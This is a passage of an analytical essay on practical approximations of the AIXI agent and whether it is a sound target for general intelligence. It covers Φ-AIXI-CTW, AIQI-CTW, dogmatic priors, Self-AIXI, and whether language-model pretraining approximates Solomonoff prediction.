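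Hutter also worked on several rival methods that need less computation because they look for one good summary of the history instead of averaging over every suffix tree. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) used a random search to find a good context tree, and their agent was competitive with MC-AIXI-CTW. In *Context Tree Maximizing* (2012), the same three reported equally good policies on six problems, including Pac-Man, in about a tenth of the time. In *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) dropped the model of the environment and learned the value of each action directly. Their agent's average reward in Pac-Man was comparable to MC-AIXI-CTW's, with less than half the processor time and 36 times less memory. On these problems, averaging over all trees and searching before every move seem to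 have taken more computation without improving the score.

### Images, audio and the limits of suffix trees

Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be "unrealistic" to expect their agent to cope with real-world image or audio data, because predicting such data well would take a very large suffix tree.

Suffix trees can grow very quickly when the agent's input is an image. If the agent receives a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels row by row, with one bit per pixel, the best clue to a pixel is often the pixel directly above it, which arrived 100 bits earlier. But a suffix tree always branches on the most recent bit first, then works backwards one bit at a time. To use the pixel above in every case, it must first branch on the 99 bits in between, which gives it $2^{100}$ leaves. The agent then has to learn a separate probability for each leaf from scratch.

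A tree that could branch directly on the pixel above would need only two leaves. Veness and colleagues suggested a more general tree whose nodes can branch on any yes-or-no question about the history. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built such an agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022).

### Φ-AIXI-CTW

In Φ-AIXI-CTW, these questions are called predicates. One might be whether more than a tenth of recent tests were positive, and another whether the agent chose a certain action in most of the last 100 cycles. A predicate can therefore summarise far more of the past than a 96-bit context.

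People supply a large set of predicates, from which the agent draws many small random groups. It removes from each group the predicates that don't affect which rewards are likely, then keeps those that survive most often. CTW averages over all the trees that can be built from these predicates, and ρUCT uses this average to plan. The values of the selected predicates define a fairly small set of states, so the agent can save its search results from one move to the next.

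Yang-Zhao and colleagues first tested the agent on four simple problems: biased rock-paper-scissors, a small taxi game, a betting game in which the good rounds depend on how many rounds have passed, and a bank-guarding game in which past visits by a suspect make a robbery more likely. The agent matched or beat U-Tree and PARSS-DT, two algorithms that build states by repeated splitting. The comparison did not include MC-AIXI-CTW, so it doesn't measure how much the predicates improved on that 2011 agent.

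The main test was controlling an epidemic in a simulated network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections, taken from email data. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and has one of three levels of immunity. That makes 12 conditions per person and over $10^{1200}$ states for the network. A susceptible person with $k$ infectious neighbours becomes exposed with probability

$$\frac{1-(1-\beta)^k}{\omega}$$

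where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $\omega$ is the person's immunity level. The agent sees only test results, and many people are untested.

At each step the agent can do nothing, vaccinate one fifth of the population, or quarantine the best-connected part of it. Quarantine lowers the agent's reward by 1 per person and lasts one step, while vaccination lowers it by 0.5 per person and lasts for the whole episode. Every positive test also lowers the reward, and ending the epidemic adds 2 per person.

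The agent kept between 23 and 34 of the 1,489 predicates. With a weak vaccine and a high penalty for infections, it learned to quarantine almost constantly, which ended the epidemic quickly. It mostly vaccinated when the vaccine was stronger, and quarantined only at certain moments. U-Tree and PARSS-DT did not improve.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that the agent's behaviour was clearly not optimal, except possibly in the weak-vaccine case. It kept vaccinating people who already had the highest level of immunity, because none of its predicates recorded how often it had vaccinated them. When the penalty for infections was lower and the vaccine weak, its actions looked almost random, but it still earned more reward than random play.

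The agent's performance depended heavily on the choice of predicates. When Random Forest, a standard method, selected them from the same set, the agent's reward fell during training. The set also contained a lot of human knowledge, such as formulas for the infection rate in different parts of the network.

### Adding models during the run

Φ-AIXI-CTW selects its predicates once, at the start, so more data cannot help if the selection is poor. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) introduces DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that can receive new models from a human operator while it runs. The agent weights each model by the accuracy of that model's past reward predictions. A new model has no record, so it starts with the weight it would have if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the whole mixture did. It can then gain influence within a few steps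 if it predicts better than the others.

No human took part in the experiments. Every 4,000 steps, the program replaced the lowest-weighted model with a new one, and the researchers raised the share of useful predicates in new models from 5% in steps of 5%. The agent did far better than U-Tree and PARSS-DT in the taxi game and in epidemic control. It also improved faster than a version in which each new model inherited the low weight of the one it replaced. In rock-paper-scissors, it eventually played optimally, but U-Tree was more stable.

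These results show that the agent can recognise a better model when it is given one. Finding one is harder, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues concede that their approach transfers "a huge burden of learning to the human expert".

### Predicting returns without planning

AIQI-CTW, the program that Kim and Lee published with their 2026 theory of model-free agents, saves computation by not planning. It uses CTW to predict the return over the next few cycles for each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally moves at random.

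The agent finds out the return from a given cycle only several cycles later. If it looks four cycles ahead, it doesn't yet know the returns for the last three. AIQI-CTW therefore uses four CTW models in rotation. Each model learns from the returns at every fourth cycle, so the return from its previous turn is complete by the time its next turn comes.

One disadvantage of predicting returns this way is that the prediction for an action depends on how the agent behaved after taking it in the past. In Kim and Lee's example, one sequence of moves earns the highest reward, but a single mistake earns nothing. If the agent inherits a long history in which the player usually made a mistake, it will predict a low return for the first move of the sequence and avoid it. An agent that plans can predict that the full sequence would earn the highest reward.

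Kim and Lee compared AIQI-CTW with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the 2011 problems and ran each test with eight random seeds. AIQI-CTW had the advantage in all three when they plotted reward against computing time. To keep the running time manageable, though, they gave MC-AIXI-CTW much less experience or search than it had needed for near-optimal play in 2011:

| Problem | Cycles, 2011 | Cycles, 2026 | Simulations per move, 2011 | Simulations per move, 2026 |
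|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 10,000 | 250 | 200 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 40 |

AIQI-CTW decides quickly enough that it could run for 100,000 cycles on each problem. The comparison is therefore good evidence that AIQI-CTW makes better use of limited computation, but it doesn't show that it would play better if both agents had plenty of time. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal scores with orders of magnitude more computation.

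The test problems have changed little since 2011. Epidemic control is much larger than anything in the original experiments, but it relies on predicates that people designed for it. None of the three papers that introduced the later agents gives a Pac-Man score for its agent. All three include biased rock-paper-scissors, a game that can be described completely by two yes-or-no questions about the previous round.

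## Does a working approximation make AIXI a practical target for general intelligence?

MC-AIXI-CTW's success at small games could support three claims. The most modest is that AIXI can inspire useful algorithms. A stronger claim is that more computing power would bring such programs closer to AIXI. The strongest is that AIXI correctly defines what builders of general intelligence should aim for.

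Veness and colleagues mainly made the modest claim that the theory of AIXI can motivate practical algorithms. They wrote that this had been unclear and that they had answered the question "in the affirmative". One working algorithm is enough to establish that. They also called their approach "scalable", a claim about computing power. Their evidence was that the agent's scores in Pac-Man rose with more experience and more search.

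In 2012 Hutter went further, calling the program a "practical breakthrough" that had finally muted the criticism that his work was only a theory, and describing AIXI as a "gold standard" for general-purpose programs. But the program's success is weak evidence that AIXI is such a standard, because a program can do well at small games when its shortcuts suit them, whatever the merits of the ideal it approximates.

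Hutter also thought that a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW could feasibly learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error. By 2015 a single algorithm, DeepMind's DQN, had learned dozens of Atari games, but it works differently from MC-AIXI-CTW. DQN trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, without using a Bayesian mixture or planning ahead.

### Would more computing power turn MC-AIXI-CTW into AIXI?

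With more computing power, MC-AIXI-CTW could run more simulations, look further ahead and use a deeper context. More search brings its choices closer to the best ones according to its own model, which averages over suffix trees. In the limit it would be Bayes-optimal, earning the highest expected reward under its prior over suffix trees. AIXI's prior covers all programs, so the two agents could still behave very differently.

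Suppose an environment reveals the binary digits of π one at a time and gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess of the next digit. A short program can compute these digits, so AIXI's mixture would learn them. *Learning Universal Predictors* states that Solomonoff's predictor makes fewer mistakes on such a sequence, however long, than there are bits in the shortest program that generates it.

A suffix tree predicts the next digit from the last few. No tree of limited depth can predict all the digits of an irrational number with certainty, even after a long time, because it would have to predict the same next digit whenever a context recurred. Its predictions would eventually repeat in a cycle, which the digits of an irrational number never do.

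It is harder to say whether a tree could do slightly better than chance. In the digits computed so far, zeros and ones seem to follow every short context about equally often. If that pattern continues, every well-used leaf will have an estimate near 1/2, and MC-AIXI-CTW will get about half of the first million digits wrong. A deeper tree doesn't help, because a context of 96 bits will rarely occur twice. More search doesn't help either, because the guesses don't affect the digits.

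This failure is consistent with the upper bound on a mixture's total error, which includes a penalty if no model in the class is right. For a tree that gives every digit of π a probability of 1/2, the penalty grows by 0.69 per digit, so the bound increases indefinitely.

The problem with predicting the digits of π also arises in more practical tasks, wherever the pattern requires calculation or a long memory. For example, an agent with a context of four cycles cannot use a door code it saw once, 500 cycles earlier.

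One reply is that the mixture can include models other than suffix trees. A weighted average of two mixtures is also a mixture, so a programmer could give half the weight to CTW and half to a program for π. This loses very little accuracy, since halving the weight of every tree raises the limit on total error by only 0.69. Even 1,000 extra models, each with the same weight as CTW, would raise it by only about 7.

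The required computing time is much higher. The agent must update every added model after each percept, real or imagined. In Pac-Man, it runs 500 four-cycle simulations per move, which produce 2,000 imagined percepts, so 1,000 extra models would need two million updates per move. CTW can average over a vast number of trees only because the trees share one set of counts, and arbitrary programs don't overlap in this way.

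Yang-Zhao and colleagues' agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, keeps only a small selection of its predicates because it was infeasible to compute an exact average over everything the full set can express.

Some programs do converge on AIXI's predictor, such as the one that runs all programs in parallel. But Genewein and colleagues write that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need "very rapidly growing compute resources to achieve linear improvements in intelligence". The claim about computing power therefore holds for some programs that are too slow to be useful, but not for MC-AIXI-CTW with its present model class.

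Even when a sequence of approximations converges to AIXI in the limit, no program in the sequence has AIXI's guarantees. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis by Sterkenburg, who found that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's method. This is easy to show for the bound on total error. For any computable predictor, one can build an environment that runs a copy of it and always outputs the bit to which the copy assigns the lower probability. The predictor's squared error is at least 1/2 on every bit, so its total error grows without bound. But the environment's program is only slightly longer than the predictor's, so the total error of Solomonoff's method stays below a constant.

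This argument applies to every learning program, so it is no reason to prefer another method to an approximation of AIXI. However, it means that a proof about AIXI does not automatically hold for a program that approximates it.

### Does every competent agent approximate AIXI?

Another objection is that the label "approximation of AIXI" explains nothing. AIXI earns a lot of reward in many environments, so one can call any agent that earns some reward in some environments a rough approximation of it. A participant in a 2012 forum discussion compared such approximations to a hot-air balloon, which gets closer to the Moon as it rises but could not reach it however much the balloon was improved.

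In his 2012 survey, Hutter counted it as a strength of the theory that researchers can regard existing approaches to AI as "effective approximations". But if chess programs and neural networks all count, the success of any one of them is no evidence that AIXI was a useful guide.

The best reply is that AIXI prescribes a particular design, in which an agent predicts with a mixture of models and plans by searching through possible futures. MC-AIXI-CTW follows this design closely, even updating its beliefs within each simulated future. DQN has a different design, so the label "AIXI approximation" excludes it if used strictly.

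The division into prediction and planning is older than AIXI, and the theory no longer seems to require it. Kim and Lee proved that their agent AIQI, which doesn't plan, eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable value. Their proof assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the correct one. If agents with and without planning can both be nearly optimal, the theory gives an engineer less guidance about which to build.

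### Is AIXI the right thing to aim for?

Even an exact copy of AIXI might be a poor agent, because its behaviour depends on its prior. The prior weights each environment by the length of its program, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine (in effect, the programming language). This choice matters little for prediction, since a different machine adds at most a constant to the number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such bound holds for an agent that acts.

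They construct a "dogmatic prior" around any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, with rewards between 0 and 1. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new prior is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any deviation will be punished forever. Deviating therefore has an expected reward below 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, even if the other 1% promises the maximum. As long as the policy itself promises more than 0.01, the agent keeps following it.

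Experience cannot correct this belief. While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict exactly the same percepts, so their relative weights never change. Only a deviation could reveal that there is no punishment, and the agent never deviates, so it can behave badly forever even though it is Bayes-optimal.

Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior built around a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI gets only a third of its predictions right, whereas an agent that guessed at random would get half right.

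The result also affects the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. If the priors differ, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. With some choices of prior for the measure, an agent that does nothing can get almost the maximum score.

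One reply that Leike and Hutter discuss is that such priors are contrived and that a natural Turing machine would avoid them. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require that it run the programs of a standard machine with little overhead, but the machine behind the dogmatic prior passes this test, needing only 7 extra bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Those bits cause a predictor to make at most about 7 extra mistakes, but they can make an agent behave badly for its whole lifetime. Someone must also choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a natural choice from how easily machines simulate one another, and found that the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

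Another reply is to make the agent explore more. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, adds bursts of exploration, and its average performance approaches the optimum whatever the prior. However, it sometimes takes actions that are, by its own estimates, very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Its guarantee is also limited because the optimum depends on the agent's present situation. An agent caught in an inescapable trap satisfies the guarantee by doing as well as possible inside the trap.

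The problem also disappears if every environment in the class is an ergodic, fully observable Markov process and the agent looks further and further ahead. MC-AIXI-CTW is probably safe from dogmatic priors in practice. Before it has any data, it gives each reward bit a probability of 1/2 after every action, so its prior doesn't favor any action over another. It also takes some actions at random. But the first protection comes from the choice of CTW, and the second comes from an exploration rule that AIXI doesn't have.

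Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but that it is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine. This significantly qualifies what Hutter wrote in 2012. AIXI is an incomplete target until someone specifies the prior, which can determine almost everything the agent does.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects on more practical grounds that agents with built-in knowledge of the Earth would do better here than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Genewein and colleagues answer that a fair comparison would first give AIXI the same data the other system learned from. A specialised system might still win on a particular set of tasks, but they argue that AIXI would eventually win as the set broadened.

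This answers the example of the car well, but it doesn't settle whether an average over all computable worlds is the right measure for a system that will operate in only one. Genewein and colleagues list this as a possible criticism of the theory and suggest choosing a Turing machine that favours relevant environments. That would amount to putting knowledge of our world into the prior, the part of AIXI's definition that its equation leaves open.

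AIXI also cannot model itself as part of the world. Its hypotheses are computable environments and AIXI is not computable, so none of them can contain another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote, proposes a different ideal agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, such an agent can cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. If this is the better ideal, AIXI is not quite the right target, even for people who accept most of the theory.

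### What proponents say now

Researchers who work on AIXI have become more cautious about its practical value. In 2022, Yang-Zhao, Ng and a colleague wrote that whether a good practical approximation can be constructed "remains an open problem" twenty years after AIXI's introduction. Ng had also co-authored the 2011 paper on MC-AIXI-CTW.

Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, wrote in a 2026 report that deriving practical algorithms that scale "remains elusive". They compare the theory of universal AI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for building a modern engine. They cite MC-AIXI-CTW as an example of progress, but add that modern AI is arguably not driven mainly by the theory.

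The same report nevertheless makes a new case for the theory's relevance, suggesting that the standard way of building large AI models may already approximate parts of AIXI. Building these models begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The argument holds only if pretraining approximates AIXI's predictor and a good predictor can do most of the planning.

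### Can prediction replace planning?

The argument about planning rests on Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI has one mixture of models for its environment and another for its own behaviour. For each action, it estimates the value of taking that action and then behaving as its model of itself predicts. It chooses the action with the highest estimate. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes this as a way to approximate AIXI's policy without exhaustive search.

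Self-AIXI chooses the action that is best now, given its usual behaviour afterwards, so it doesn't have to find the best sequence of future actions. If it finds an improvement, its model of itself learns to expect the improved behaviour, and later choices can build on that. Self-AIXI therefore does gradually, by learning over its lifetime, the work that AIXI does by searching ahead.

The original proof that this leads to optimal behaviour had gaps. Kim and Lee say it used unjustified assumptions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that the proof assumes Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, but doesn't construct a set of policies for which this is true. Such a set is hard to construct because changing it also changes Self-AIXI's policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* includes a theorem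 that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI.

Kim and Lee repaired the proof by adding random actions at a fixed rate. Their version eventually comes within a margin of the best achievable value, and the margin depends on how often it acts at random. It still needs a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can provide. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Prediction can therefore replace planning in theory, but the theorem applies to an idealised agent and doesn't establish how long the learning would take.

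### Does pretraining approximate universal prediction?

The argument about pretraining starts from its scoring rule. For each symbol, the network loses $-\log p$ points, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Suppose that each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random, so that the data as a whole follow a mixture $\xi$. The expected loss of a predictor $\rho$ is then

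$$H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

$H(\xi)$ is the randomness in the data, which no predictor can remove. $D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$ measures how far the predictor is from the mixture and is zero only when they are the same. A perfectly trained network would therefore make the same predictions as a Bayesian who knew how often each kind of source occurs. If the sources were random programs, its predictions would match those of Solomonoff's method.

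*Learning Universal Predictors* tested this idea with networks trained on the output of random programs written in a seven-instruction language. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and produced at most 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted the output better. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also became slightly more accurate on a separate set of 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

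In another experiment, researchers trained networks on sequences from random suffix trees. CTW is the optimal predictor for these sequences, and the largest Transformer matched it. This shows that a network can learn from examples to make the same predictions that the learning component of MC-AIXI-CTW calculates exactly. But the Transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, whereas CTW works at any length.

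The 2024 paper proves that training converges on Solomonoff's predictor if the network can represent that predictor and the training process can find it, but it calls these assumptions "unrealistic". It also cannot guarantee that its networks were universal.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that if a network's expected loss over a whole sequence is within $\eta$ bits of the minimum, its extra prediction error, averaged over all environments, is at most of order $\eta$. But in a single environment with prior weight $w$, the extra error can be of order $\eta/w$.

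For example, a network might predict perfectly except after one opening sequence, which occurs once in a million times. After that opening, it assigns probability 1/2 to each of the next 10,000 bits. This raises its expected loss by at most 0.01 bits, which would be hard to notice. But in an environment that always starts with this opening and then continues predictably, the network's total squared error is about 5,000. An exact Bayesian predictor's total would stay below 14 if the environment had a prior weight of one in a million.

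More training can reduce the gap $\eta$, but Li and Teng show that for any $\eta > 0$, the error can grow exponentially with complexity in infinitely many environments. A model can therefore be very close to universal prediction on average and still fail in rare environments. They also show that if a group of environments becomes $C$ times more common after training, the error is at most of order $\log C + C\eta$. This is a reason to add artificial training data for rare but important tasks.

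### A derivation or an interpretation?

Genewein and colleagues say that these arguments "may add some theoretical justification" for large-scale pretraining, but are "neither complete nor conclusive". The arguments seem to be an after-the-fact interpretation of large language models. Such models existed before Self-AIXI and the experiments with random programs, and their designers did not derive them from AIXI's equation.

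A network trained perfectly on any mixture of sources predicts like a Bayesian, even if the mixture doesn't use a universal prior. A network trained on the internet learns a prior that reflects what people write. *Learning Universal Predictors* treats this as an advantage, because human text is closer to the tasks people care about than the output of random programs. But explaining the network's abilities this way relies on Bayesian prediction in general, and makes little use of the universal prior that distinguishes AIXI from other Bayesian agents.

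The match with Self-AIXI is also loose. Self-AIXI uses its predictions about the world and itself to evaluate every action. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, current practice typically uses the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for a policy, then improves the policy with model-free reinforcement learning on past results. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far this training, or the planning software that developers build around models, does what AIXI's planner does.

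An interpretation can still become useful if it leads engineers to do something they otherwise would not. The clearest candidate is the proposal in *Learning Universal Predictors* to mix the output of random programs into the training data of large models. The theory of universal prediction gives reason to expect this to help, though experience with language models gives little. The small gains on the 15 tasks are encouraging, but they come from small networks trained only on such output.
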